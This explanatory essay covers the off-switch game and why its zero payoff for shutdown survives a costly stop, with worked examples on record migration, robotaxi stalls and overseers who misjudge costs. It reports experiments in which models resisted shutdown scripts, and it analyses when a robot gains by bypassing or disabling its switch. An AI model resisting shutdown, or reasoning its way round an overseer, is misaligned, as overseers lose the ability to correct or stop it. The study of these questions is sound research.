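# The zero payoff for switching off in the off-switch game: what it assumes

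## What is the off-switch game, and where does the zero come in?

The off-switch game is a simple mathematical model of a machine and a person who can turn it off. The machine can take a particular action, stop on its own, or tell the person its plan and let her decide. AI safety researchers use the model to work out when a machine built to serve a person's interests would leave that person in control of the switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *The Off-Switch Game*. They compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects must each decide whether to betray the other, because both are simple scenarios that represent many more complicated ones. At the most extreme, they suggest, the two players could represent humanity and all AI systems combined.

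Any such model needs a payoff for the outcome in which the machine stops. "The Off-Switch Game" sets it to zero, and later work on the game has kept that number. What the zero means depends on how the rest of the game works. It is easy to misread as a claim that stopping does no harm, which would be false for many real jobs.

### Why a machine might avoid the switch

Staying on is a useful step towards almost any goal, because a system will usually achieve less of its goal once somebody has turned it off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this point in 2008. Stuart Russell, one of the four people behind the off-switch game, puts it more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot may have a reason to block its switch even if it places no value on its own existence. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, connects this worry to the dominant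 way of building AI agents, which is to train them to score as highly as possible on a fixed measure of reward. In many cases, such an agent can only go on scoring while it runs.

The coffee argument has gaps. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks it into steps. For a wide range of goals and situations, staying on would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal. Agents with such goals are therefore likely to try to stay on, and so are likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks the weak point is the move from one goal to all of the agent's goals. An agent may also have the goal of respecting what people want, which can conflict with staying on. Until somebody specifies the agent's goals and their weights, the argument shows that the agent has a reason to avoid the switch, but leaves open whether other reasons outweigh it.

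Experiments have given similar results. In one that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. Apparently, an unfinished task can be enough to make a model resist shutdown, and clear instructions are enough to stop some models from resisting.

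Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to test the coffee argument in a formal decision problem. Their robot aims to do what is good for the person overseeing it, rather than pursue a fixed goal like fetching coffee, but it is unsure what would be good for her.

### Scoring outcomes

Comparing a robot's options requires numbers for how good each outcome is, which decision theorists call utilities. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) defines a utility function as one that assigns a number to every outcome so that a better-liked outcome always has a higher number. The numbers represent which outcomes a person would choose over others, and need not measure money or pleasure.

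The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a day trip has a three in four chance of being worth 8 to somebody and a one in four chance of rain, which would make it worth −12. Its expected utility is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 12 = 3. If staying at home has utility 0, a person who maximizes expected utility goes on the trip, even though it may rain.

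### The players, their choices and the zeros

There are two players, a robot (which may be a piece of software) and a human overseer. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act without giving the overseer a say, for instance by disabling the off switch first. This is bypassing.
- It can tell her what it proposes to do and wait. This is deferring.
- It can switch itself off.

If the robot defers, the overseer can either switch it off or let it go ahead, in which case it does exactly what it proposed.

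The action has some utility for the overseer, written U_a, which may be positive or negative. Wängberg and colleagues model it as a draw by Nature before the game starts, which the overseer sees and the robot does not. The robot has only a belief about U_a, meaning a probability for each value it might have. They assume that the overseer cannot simply write out her preferences for the robot, because people who give objectives to complex AI systems can't either. They add in a footnote that an off switch would be useful even if the robot knew her preferences perfectly, because she might know a fact about the world that makes the action disastrous.

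Both players have the same payoff, namely the overseer's utility. The robot earns nothing extra for staying on or for finishing. These are the payoffs:

| The robot's choice | Overseer would switch it off | Overseer would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U_a |
| Bypass | U_a | U_a |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The middle row has the same entry twice because a robot that bypasses the overseer acts regardless of what she would have preferred. Three of the six cells are zero. One is the top left cell, where the robot defers and the overseer switches it off. The other two are in the bottom row, because a robot that has already switched itself off leaves the overseer nothing to decide.

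"The Off-Switch Game" assigns a utility of 0 to the robot switching itself off, "without loss of generality". Mathematicians use this phrase for a simplifying assumption when a proof of the simple case also covers all the others. Here it is a claim about the scale used to measure utility, and the claim has a short proof. The top left cell contains the same zero, so the overseer is indifferent between stopping the robot and having it stop itself.

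Later writers describe the zero in slightly different words. In Wängberg and colleagues' version, the robot shuts itself down, "achieving zero utility". Neth describes the option as doing nothing, with a payoff of zero. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses a different model, in which the robot and overseer each know something the other does not, but it keeps "the convention that shutdown yields 0".

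### Booking a hotel

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, works through the game with a robot assistant called Robbie, who could book an expensive hotel for a woman called Harriet. Robbie has little idea how she would feel about the hotel and its price. The booking's net value to her could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely, so the average is +10. Switching off here just means that Robbie drops out of the booking, "which we define to have value 0".

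With only those two options, Robbie books, because 10 is more than 0. There is a 40% chance that Harriet will wish it hadn't.

Suppose Robbie instead explains the plan and waits. With probability 0.4 the hotel has a negative value for Harriet, and she says no, which scores 0. With probability 0.6 it has a positive value, between 0 and 60 with an average of 30, and she says yes. The expected utility of deferring is therefore 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18, against 10 for booking outright. The extra 8 comes entirely from avoiding the bad bookings, which would happen 40% of the time and have an average value of −20 for Harriet.

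Deferring also helps a pessimistic robot. Russell mentions a range of −60 to +40 for the hotel's value to Harriet. The average is −10, so Robbie would drop the booking if it could not ask. If it can ask, there is a 40% chance that Harriet likes the hotel, with an average value of 20 when she does, so deferring is worth 8, compared with 0 for dropping the booking.

### The incentive to defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for what the robot gains by deferring, compared with the best it could do without the overseer:

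Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

E is the expected value, the average weighted by the robot's beliefs, and π(U_a) is the probability that the overseer lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U_a to her. The first term is the expected utility of deferring. The cases in which she stops the robot add nothing to it, since they score zero. The second term is the larger of E[U_a], the value of bypassing her, and 0, the value of switching off at once. (The sentence that introduces Δ in the original paper refers to the robot's action where it should refer to deferring, but the formula is right.) In the hotel example, Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

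In the game, a rational overseer lets the robot go ahead exactly when U_a is at least zero and otherwise switches it off. Theorem 1, the paper's main result, is that Δ is never negative when the overseer is rational, whatever the robot believes. If the robot also thinks the action might be good for her and might be bad for her, Δ is strictly positive, and deferring is the single best choice.

The proof has two cases. If the action is good for the overseer, or at least does her no harm, she allows it, so deferring scores U_a, the same as bypassing her and at least as much as stopping at once. If the action is bad for her, she stops it, so deferring scores 0, the same as stopping at once and better than bypassing her. Deferring therefore matches the better alternative in either case, and the robot doesn't need to know which case it is in. Its expected value is E[max{U_a, 0}]. A robot that decides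 alone has to pick one option for both cases, so it can expect at most max{E[U_a], 0}, which is never greater.

The same comparison explains the strict gain. Bypassing loses value in bad cases, and switching off at once loses value in good ones. Δ is the smaller of these two expected losses, so it is positive when both kinds of case are possible. For Robbie's original booking, the expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8 from bypassing and 0.6 × 30 = 18 from switching off, so Δ is 8, as before.

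The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Neth gives Robbie a range from −10 to +90, so the robot is 90% sure Harriet would like the hotel. Booking outright is then worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only half a point more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the gain, Δ, for robots whose beliefs follow a bell curve. Δ grows as the beliefs spread out and shrinks as their average moves away from zero in either direction. At complete certainty Δ is zero, because a robot that already knows what the overseer will decide learns nothing by asking. If the overseer is rational, such a robot has no reason either to disable its switch or to keep it. If she might press the switch by mistake, that would be enough reason to disable it.

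"The Off-Switch Game" likens Theorem 1 to a result about the value of information that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Given some assumptions about how a decision-maker reasons, free information can never leave them foreseeably worse off. Harriet's yes or no is free information about whether U_a is positive.

Neth questions those assumptions. Good's result requires an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Designers might well want an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such an agent can sometimes prefer to avoid information because it might be misleading. Following the standard rule exactly is also computationally intractable for large problems, so a realistic agent would approximate it. These are fair objections to treating the theorem as a guarantee about real systems, but they don't affect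 the proof, and they would apply whatever the payoff for switching off.

### A switch that goes off at random

Robbie gains from waiting because Harriet's decision to stop it reflects her wishes, not simply because somebody can stop it. Suppose instead that Robbie announces its plan and a faulty circuit then turns it off 40% of the time, regardless of Harriet's wishes. Harriet also says no 40% of the time, but the circuit cancels good bookings as often as bad ones. The bookings that survive are still worth 10 on average, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. That is a third of what asking Harriet is worth, and less than the 10 Robbie would get by booking at once.

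The result holds for any random switch. If the robot gets to act with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U_a], which always lies between the value of stopping (0) and the value of acting (E[U_a]). The robot therefore never does better by waiting than by taking the better option straight away. When the action looks good on average, such a robot has a reason to disable the switch, and the coffee argument applies again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use lightning as an example of a random stop. The overseer differs from lightning because her decision depends on U_a, so the robot can take her pressing the switch as evidence that its plan was bad.

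### Stopping halfway

In the hotel example, if Robbie is switched off, nobody has booked anything and Harriet is where she was before. It is fair to call that "doing nothing", and scoring it as 0 seems natural.

Other jobs are harder to abandon partway. Suppose a company has an AI agent moving its customer records from an old system to a new one, and an overseer can halt it at any time. If she halts it before it begins, all the records are still in the old system. If she halts it halfway through, some customers are in the old system and some are in the new one. Staff who look up a customer may find no record or an outdated copy, and someone will have to sort out which version is right. Letting the agent finish could be worse if it is garbling the records as it copies them, which is the sort of problem the switch is for. The overseer has to choose between a finished move that may be faulty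 and a half-finished one that certainly needs repair, and neither restores the records to their original state.

The payoff table still assigns zero to stopping. If stopping halfway does harm, can that zero be right, and does the theorem still hold?

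## Why can switching off be scored as zero when stopping has a cost?

Switching off can be scored as zero even when stopping does harm, and the theorem still holds. Zero on a utility scale is only a reference point, like 0 °C on a thermometer. The off-switch game measures from the outcome in which the robot is off, so U_a is how much better or worse things go for the overseer if the robot acts instead. Any harm from stopping therefore raises U_a.

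In the customer records example, it is natural to measure each outcome against the day before the move began. Suppose that on this scale a finished, accurate move is worth 6 points to the overseer and a move halted halfway is worth −4, because staff have to spend time putting the split records back together. The game measures from the halted move instead, so halting scores 0 and finishing scores 10. Finishing is 10 points better on either scale, and only that difference matters in choosing between the two. In the hotel example, both scales have the same zero, so the choice of scale makes no difference.

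V is the overseer's payoff if the robot finishes, and c is the cost of stopping, so halting has a payoff of −c. The advantage of finishing over halting is therefore D = V + c. D is U_a in the original game. It can be positive even when V is negative, because finishing a bad job is sometimes better than abandoning it.

### The proof

A "state" here means everything that affects the payoffs and that neither player can change, such as whether the agent is garbling the records. Within one state, V and c are fixed, so the payoff depends only on whether the action goes through (V) or doesn't (−c). *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) also uses one payoff for the action going through and another for its not going through, and both can differ from state to state.

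1. In each state, add that state's c to both payoffs. The payoff of halting goes from −c to 0, and the payoff of finishing goes from V to V + c, which is D.
2. Take any strategy, meaning a full plan for what the robot and the overseer will do. Write g for the probability that the action goes through in a given state under that plan. The original expected payoff in that state is gV − (1 − g)c, which rearranges to gD − c. The new one is gD. The difference is c, whatever g is.
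3. Average over the states, weighting each by its probability. The new expected payoff is E[gD] and the original one is E[gD] − E[c]. Since g does not appear in E[c], the difference is the same for every strategy.
4. Compare any two strategies. Both have moved up by E[c], so the better one is still better, and by the same amount. Δ, the gain from deferring over the robot's best alternative, is one of these differences, so it doesn't change either.

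The proof allows c to differ between states. Step 1 adds a large number where a halt would do a lot of harm and a small one where it would do little. Every strategy's average still changes by the same amount, because every strategy faces the same states with the same probabilities. That would fail if the robot's choice could make the states where halting does more harm more likely, for example if a half-done job got messier while the robot waited.

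The proof also requires no assumptions about the overseer. The probability g could come from a careful expert, a careless one or the faulty circuit that switched Robbie off at random. The overseer's judgment matters only for Theorem 1, and the earlier argument for that theorem still holds with D in place of U_a. On the original scale, deferring to a rational overseer gives the larger of V and −c in every state, which is the smaller loss when both are negative.

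In the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, "without loss of generality" need only mean this. Garber and colleagues take the same step in an example about a bug-fixing assistant, where they "normalize" the payoff for not acting to zero in every state. Elsewhere they keep that payoff general. One kind of overseer they describe decides by her estimate of D, which is the average of the acting payoff minus the not-acting payoff, given what she can see.

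### Halfway through the records

Suppose we score the half-finished move in days of staff work gained or lost, compared with the day before the move began. If the agent is copying the records accurately, finishing is worth 6. If it is garbling them, finishing is worth −6, because staff will have to repair the new system. The two cases are equally likely, and only the overseer can tell which one she is in. Halting is worth −4 in either case, and both the overseer and the agent know that.

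| The agent's choice | Accurate copying | Garbled copying | Average | Average after adding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | 6 | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| Bypass | 6 | −6 | 0 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

If the agent defers, the overseer lets an accurate move finish and halts a garbled one, since losing 4 days is better than losing 6. Deferring is worth 1 day on average, compared with 0 for bypassing her and −4 for stopping at once. Adding 4 to every payoff puts stopping at zero, as the game requires. D is then 10 for accurate copying and −2 for garbled copying, and the averages are 5 for deferring, 4 for bypassing her and 0 for stopping. Δ is 1 on both scales because deferring still beats bypassing, the next best option, by 1.

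The last column still accounts for the full cost of stopping, even though its bottom row is now 0. The cost now appears in the other two rows, as credit to the agent for the repair work that a finished move avoids. The same would happen with a cost of 400.

Suppose the half-moved records are harder to repair, so that halting has a payoff of −8. Finishing even a garbled move, at −6, is now better than abandoning it. A rational overseer therefore never halts the agent, and deferring and bypassing both average 0. Adding 8 to every payoff sets switching off to 0 and raises both averages to 8. Δ is zero because the overseer would never want to use the switch, even though it still works and her judgment is still good. The agent gains nothing by asking her, but it has no reason to get round her either.

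The switch stops being useful at c = 6, where repairing split records takes as long as repairing garbled ones. Below that, Δ is (6 − c)/2, which is 3 when stopping requires no repairs and falls by half a point for each extra day of repairs.

### Stops that did harm

Some of the best-documented examples of stops that cause problems involve driverless taxis, because a car that halts in the wrong place becomes an obstacle. On March 31, 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan and could not move. A traffic officer counted at least 100 cars, GDN Online reported. According to Gioino (2026), some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Police reported no injuries.

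A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 had worse effects. A substation fire blacked out roughly 30% of the city, and more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, found that at least 63 retrievals had to be done by hand and that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. A filing by SFMTA, which runs the city's streets and public transport, lists three events in which the cars directly affected the fire department's response. According to the filing, the city's records don't fully capture the effect on emergency services, so three may be an undercount.

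Other stops do little harm. When NHTSA (2022), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Cruise, it warned that stopped cars were becoming "unexpected roadway obstacles" that other drivers might hit, and that stranded passengers might get hurt while leaving them. By the time it closed the case, NHTSA (2024) was less worried about cars that had become stuck. None of the stuck-car incidents it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury, and the risk depended heavily on where the car was and whether its hazard lights made it easy to see. In its review of hard braking, however, the regulator found that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of them with injuries.

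None of these accounts describes an overseer who weighed the options and then halted a particular car. They are evidence about the size of c, but little evidence of how people use off switches. They also don't establish V, and judging whether stopping was right requires both V and c. A car that can't make sense of a dark intersection might do more damage by driving through it, in which case stopping was right even though an ambulance had to wait.

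The game scores both players by the overseer's utility, so c includes only the losses she cares about. A delayed ambulance counts only as far as she cares about the patient, and an overseer who thinks only about her own fleet would put c too low. The regulator has tried to make companies take losses to other people seriously. In an open letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described driverless cars that had "blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters", and pointed out that human drivers who do this face fines and even jail.

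Stopping the same car can do little harm on a quiet side street and a lot of harm on an overpass, so a single value of c would describe robotaxis poorly. The proof allows c to vary by state. In the records example, suppose that halting an accurate copy has a payoff of −2, because every record already moved is correct, and halting a garbled copy has a payoff of −5. The overseer still stops only the garbled copy, since −5 is better than −6. Deferring averages 0.5, bypassing 0 and switching off −3.5. Rescaling adds 2 in the accurate state and 5 in the garbled state, an average of 3.5, so the three averages become 4, 3.5 and 0, and Δ remains 0.5.

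### How a known cost shrinks the gain

When both players know the cost of stopping, deferring to a rational overseer is never the wrong choice, but there can be very little to gain from it. The records example has only two possible values of D. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze a smoother case, in which the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve.

Let D have mean m and standard deviation σ. Their second theorem covers any overseer, rational or not, and splits Δ into two parts:

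Δ = σ² × (average steepness of the overseer's policy) − |m| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess)

Her policy is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead, as a function of D, and its steepness is how quickly that probability rises with D. Without asking her, the robot's best guess is to act if m is positive and stop if m is negative. Asking her is valuable if her decisions follow D closely, and more valuable the less the robot knows. But each time she overrules a guess that was good on average, the robot gives up some of that average.

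A rational overseer's policy jumps from 0 to 1 at D = 0. The average steepness is then just the height of the robot's bell curve at that point, which is φ(m/σ)/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that she overrules the guess is Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the area under the standard curve to the left of a point. So

Δ = σφ(m/σ) − |m|Φ(−|m|/σ).

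Suppose V has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. If switching off has a known cost c, then every value of V measured relative to switching off rises by c, so the mean m becomes c and the standard deviation stays at 10.

| Cost of stopping (c = m) | Δ | Chance that the overseer halts the robot | Average saving when she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.99 | 50% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 16% | 5.3 |
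| 20 | 0.085 | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Doubling the cost of stopping from 10 to 20 cuts the gain to about a tenth. The overseer halts the robot much less often, and each halt saves less, because the projects still worth stopping would lose only slightly more than that cost.

If the action looks bad on average, a small cost of stopping can also increase the gain from deferring, because it makes the robot less sure what to do and the overseer's answer more useful. Suppose the spread is the same but V averages −20. When stopping is free, Δ is 0.085, because the robot is fairly confident that it should stop. Δ rises to 3.99 at a cost of 20, where continuing and stopping look equally good, and falls back to 0.085 at a cost of 40. Raising a known cost reduces the gain from deferring only once continuing looks at least as good as stopping.

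The size of Δ matters because the theorem leaves out other losses that could offset it. Garber and colleagues assume that asking the overseer subtracts nothing from the payoff, and they credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the main results of the original game need this assumption. Suppose answering the agent takes two days of the overseer's time. In the records example, asking is still worthwhile when stopping has a payoff of 0, since asking gains 3, but not when stopping has a payoff of −4 and asking gains only 1.

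The overseer's mistakes also reduce the gain from asking her, and she has to be more accurate when stopping has a higher cost. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with the same probability in every case. When stopping is free, the agent in the records example should ask her as long as she is right more than half the time. At c = 4 she has to be right more than five times in six, and at c = 5 more than eleven times in twelve. Most of the damage from her mistakes comes from halting an accurate move, which loses its 6 days of benefit and adds the cost of the halt.

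### Leaving the cost out of the robot's beliefs

Setting the payoff of stopping to zero is harmless only if the designer carries out the rescaling by giving the robot beliefs about D. It is easy to give it beliefs about V instead.

Suppose the company's engineers find that, of the past migrations that ran to the end, half were worth 6 and half were worth −6, and they build those figures into the agent. They then copy the payoff table from the original game, with its zero for switching off. Together these steps imply that halting leaves the company as it was before the move began, which omits the cost of 4, although each step looks reasonable on its own.

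This does little harm when the agent can ask a rational overseer, because she works out D for herself, whatever the agent believes, and halts the right jobs. The agent overestimates the value of asking (3 instead of 1), but asking is still the right choice.

Scoring stopping as 0 becomes a problem when the agent has nobody to ask. Suppose finishing the move is worth either 5 or −7 days of staff work with equal probability, so that V averages −1. An agent that scores stopping as 0 will stop. But stopping is actually worth −4, so on average the agent loses 3 more days of staff work than if it had finished the move.

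The agent can also draw the wrong lesson from the overseer's answer. When halting costs 8 and she lets every move finish, an agent whose beliefs describe V takes her permission as proof that the copying is accurate, because it expects her to have halted a garbled move. In fact there is still an even chance that the records are garbled, because she lets even a garbled move finish when stopping would be worse. An agent that learns from such answers could become very confident in a faulty method. A halt shows that D is negative. Permission shows that D is at least zero, which on the original scale means only that V is no worse than −c.

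So it matters where the robot's data come from. Results from finished jobs are evidence about V, and the designer has to add c to get D. An overseer's past decisions to allow or halt jobs are evidence about D, which already includes c, so adding it again would count it twice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied how uncertain the robot should be. They modeled a designer who builds a robot for a population of customers, each of whom gives a noisy signal of what they want. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. They concluded that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. Leaving out c instead shifts the center of the robot's beliefs, so a robot with exactly the right amount of uncertainty can still be off by 4 points.

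### Choosing the zero and choosing the unit

Because c can vary, the rescaling adds a different number in each state. This is harmless, but multiplying by a different number in each state is not, so all states must still share the same scale.

Suppose a robot serves two equally common kinds of customer. Acting is 1 point better than stopping for a keen customer and 1 point worse for a reluctant one, so D is +1 or −1 and averages 0. If the robot can't ask the customer, it has no reason to prefer acting to stopping. Multiplying the reluctant customer's payoffs by 10 makes D +1 or −10, with an average of −4.5, so the robot should stop. Multiplying only the keen customer's payoffs by 10 makes the average +4.5, so the robot should act. Each customer would make the same choice between acting and stopping in all three versions, but the best choice for a robot that can't ask changes.

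Theorem 1 still holds after these changes. A rational reluctant customer halts the robot whether the loss is 1 or 10, and a rational keen customer lets it go ahead. Whether deferring is best depends only on the sign of D in each state, and multiplying D by a positive number never changes its sign. Δ stays at half a point in these three versions, although rescaling some states and not others will generally change its size.

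Wängberg and colleagues simplify the game by merging all the cases in which U_a is positive or zero, and all those in which it is negative, on the grounds that positive linear rescaling never affects strategic play. They still describe the robot's situation with five numbers: the average gain, the average loss, the probability that U_a is at least zero, and the probability that the overseer decides rationally in each of the two cases. They need the averages because the value of bypassing the overseer depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. That value is the average gain times the probability of a gain, plus the average loss times the probability of a loss.

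Once the overseer can make mistakes, the sizes of the gains and losses also affect whether the robot should defer. With gains and losses of 1, it should defer to anyone who is right more than half the time. If the reluctant customer stands to lose 10, it should defer only if customers are right more than ten times in eleven, because wrongly allowing the action loses ten times what correctly allowing it gains. Otherwise the robot should stop.

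The choice of zero is therefore a matter of convenience, but choosing the unit requires a judgment about how much one outcome matters compared with another, which can't be derived from a theorem about the off switch. For a single person, we can base that judgment on the gambles she would accept, but customers' choices between acting and stopping don't show how one customer's loss compares with another's gain.

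### What the proof relies on

- The robot compares its options by expected utility. A robot that looks only at the worst case can change its mind after the rescaling. Suppose that in one state V is −5 and c is 8, and in another V is −7 and c is 0. On the original scale the worst result of bypassing is −7 and the worst result of switching off is −8, so this robot bypasses. After the rescaling those figures are −7 and 0, and it switches off. Deferring to a rational overseer is at least as good as either option in both states, so on either scale even this robot does no worse by asking.

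- The overseer acts on D. The rescaling works for any overseer, but Theorem 1 needs one who compares finishing the job with abandoning it now. If she ignores c and compares finishing with never having started, she will halt some jobs that she should let finish.

- Stopping has the same payoff however and whenever it comes. The game gives one payoff to the robot switching itself off and to the overseer switching it off. Suppose that finishing is worth −1 or −6, with equal probability, and that the overseer's switch cuts the agent off mid-record at a cost of 4. Deferring is then worth −2.5. If the agent can shut itself down tidily at a cost of 2, it does better to stop without asking, and the theorem fails. The way a machine stops can matter a great deal. NHTSA (2025) describes a software fault that could make a Cruise car try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where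 it was, including when a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path. Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix it. Timing matters in the same way: if the records get more tangled while the agent waits for an answer, stopping after the wait costs more than stopping before it, and one zero can't stand for both.

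## What happens when the overseer misjudges the cost of stopping?

Theorem 1 requires an overseer who correctly weighs V, the value of finishing, against c, the cost of stopping, but people can easily misjudge c. A manager who notices that an agent is garbling customer records may halt it at once, without thinking about the split records this will leave behind.

The overseer acts on an estimate ĉ of the true cost of stopping, c. She lets the robot go ahead when V ≥ −ĉ, but the right rule is V ≥ −c. If she takes the game's zero to mean that stopping does no harm, then ĉ = 0. Overestimating V by 3 points for every job has the same effect on her decisions as overestimating c by 3, so ĉ can also represent some mistakes about V.

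Suppose the overseer sees V and the robot doesn't, but the robot knows both c and ĉ. Cases where she lacks information about the cost are a separate problem.

### What a wrong threshold costs

Deferring and bypassing have the same result whenever she lets the robot go ahead. They differ only when she stops it. Deferring then scores −c and bypassing scores V, so deferring gains −c − V, which is −(V + c). The gain of deferring over bypassing is therefore

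E[−(V + c); V < −ĉ].

The part after the semicolon restricts the average to the cases in which she stops the robot, and every other case counts as zero. The quantity −(V + c) is the amount each stop saves, which is positive if finishing would have been worse than stopping and negative if it would have been better.

When the overseer underestimates the cost of stopping, so that ĉ is below c, she stops some jobs she should have let finish. She is right to stop jobs with V below −c, and those stops save exactly what a rational overseer's would. But she also stops jobs with V between −c and −ĉ. Each of these stops loses V + c compared with letting the job finish, and her mistake causes no other loss.

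A small gap between ĉ and c causes little loss, because few jobs fall between the two thresholds and those that do are close calls. Halving the gap roughly halves both the number of wrong stops and the average loss from each, so the total loss falls to about a quarter.

### An overseer who ignores the cost

If she ignores the cost altogether, she halts every job with a negative V. The gain of deferring over bypassing becomes

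P(V < 0) × (average harm of the actions she would stop − c),

where the harm of an action is −V. Deferring beats bypassing only if that average harm exceeds c. It isn't enough for some of the jobs she halts to be much worse than stopping, because she also halts the mildly bad ones.

In the records example, an accurate move is worth 6 days of staff work and a garbled one −6, with equal probability. If halting costs 8 days, an overseer who ignores that cost halts the garbled move and turns a loss of 6 into a loss of 8. Deferring to her then averages (6 − 8)/2 = −1, while bypassing her averages 0. A rational overseer would never use the switch at this cost, so deferring to her would also average 0. The agent has a reason to bypass the overseer only because she misjudges the cost.

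In the earlier bell curve example, where V has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the cost of stopping can be higher before an overseer who ignores it does more harm than good on average. The actions with a negative V do an average harm of 10 × √(2/π), or about 7.98. If the cost of stopping is below that, her stops still help on average. If it is higher, the robot does better by bypassing her.

Most people who misjudge a cost will not ignore it completely. Theorem 2 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, with its steepness and overruling terms, can handle these cases too. Her policy now jumps at V = −ĉ instead of V = −c. The average steepness is the height of the bell curve at that point, φ(ĉ/σ)/σ, and she overrules the robot with probability Φ(−ĉ/σ). With V averaging zero, the gain is

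Δ = σφ(ĉ/σ) − cΦ(−ĉ/σ).

For a true cost of 10, this works out as follows:

| Cost she acts on (ĉ) | Chance that she halts the robot | Gain of deferring over bypassing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −1.01 |
| 3 | 38% | −0.01 |
| 5 | 31% | 0.44 |
| 10 (correct) | 16% | 0.83 |
| 15 | 7% | 0.63 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.31 |

If stopping truly costs 10 points, the overseer only has to recognize about 3 of them for deferring to break even. She needs to be more accurate as the cost rises. If the true cost is 15, she has to act on a cost of at least 9.7, and if it is 20, at least 15.7. At a cost of 20, the robot so rarely needs stopping that a modest number of wrong stops cancels out the benefit of the right ones.

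### Underrating the cost and overrating it

The table has no negative entries when ĉ is above c, and this holds whatever the robot believes. An overseer who overestimates the cost stops the robot only when V is below −ĉ, which is below −c. Every stop she makes is therefore better than letting the robot act, so deferring to her is at least as good as bypassing her.

An overseer who overestimates the cost of stopping may allow projects she should cancel. Suppose a robot has not yet started a project, so dropping it costs nothing, and the project is worth either 2 or −6 with equal probability. The overseer has told her colleagues that the project will go ahead, and she acts as if cancelling it would cost 8. She therefore allows it in both cases. The robot averages −2 whether it defers to her or bypasses her, but scores 0 if it drops the project itself, so it has a reason to stop without asking.

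When the overseer underrates the cost of stopping, every job she allows has V above −c and so beats stopping. The robot then never does better by switching itself off than by asking her. Underrating can only give the robot a reason to bypass her, while overrating can only give it a reason to switch itself off. For anyone who wants to keep control of a machine, underrating is more worrying, because a robot that stops itself too readily wastes opportunities, but the overseer can usually start it again.

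There is some evidence that overseers tend to let an agent proceed. Claude Code, a coding agent, asks its user for permission before it runs certain commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which suggests that approving them can become a habit. An overseer who approves out of habit behaves like one with a very high ĉ. The agent has no reason to get round her, but the switch gives her very little protection.

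The 97% approval rate doesn't establish that users are too lenient, though. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic points out. The rate also doesn't show whether the other 3% were the harmful ones. Finding out would require a record of what each command would have done, which is much harder to collect.

### Random mistakes

So far the overseer has made the same mistake every time. The published models mostly give her random mistakes instead.

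Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a "noisily rational" overseer, who lets the robot go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−D/β)).

β measures how unreliable she is, in the same units as D. If continuing is better than stopping by β, she allows it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3β, 95% of the time. When β is close to zero she is rational, and when it is very large she might as well toss a coin. The idea is that people occasionally get unimportant decisions wrong and seldom get important ones wrong.

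This can also be read as a model of misjudged costs. An overseer who knows V perfectly but randomly misestimates c makes exactly these choices if her errors follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one) with scale β. The important assumption is that her estimate is right on average.

Suppose she oversees the records agent and the cost of halting is 4. At that cost, asking a rational overseer gains 1 day. The agent gains 0.70 by asking her at β = 2, gains almost nothing at β = 5, and loses 0.80 at β = 10. Most of the shortfall again comes from her halting accurate moves, although she makes that mistake less often than she allows inaccurate ones.

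Their example of an overseer whom a machine should not defer to is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car is nearly certain that it should drive safely to school, and the child is unlikely to understand a fault in the car's driving, let alone respond to it sensibly. They add that the argument is about reasoning ability and clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

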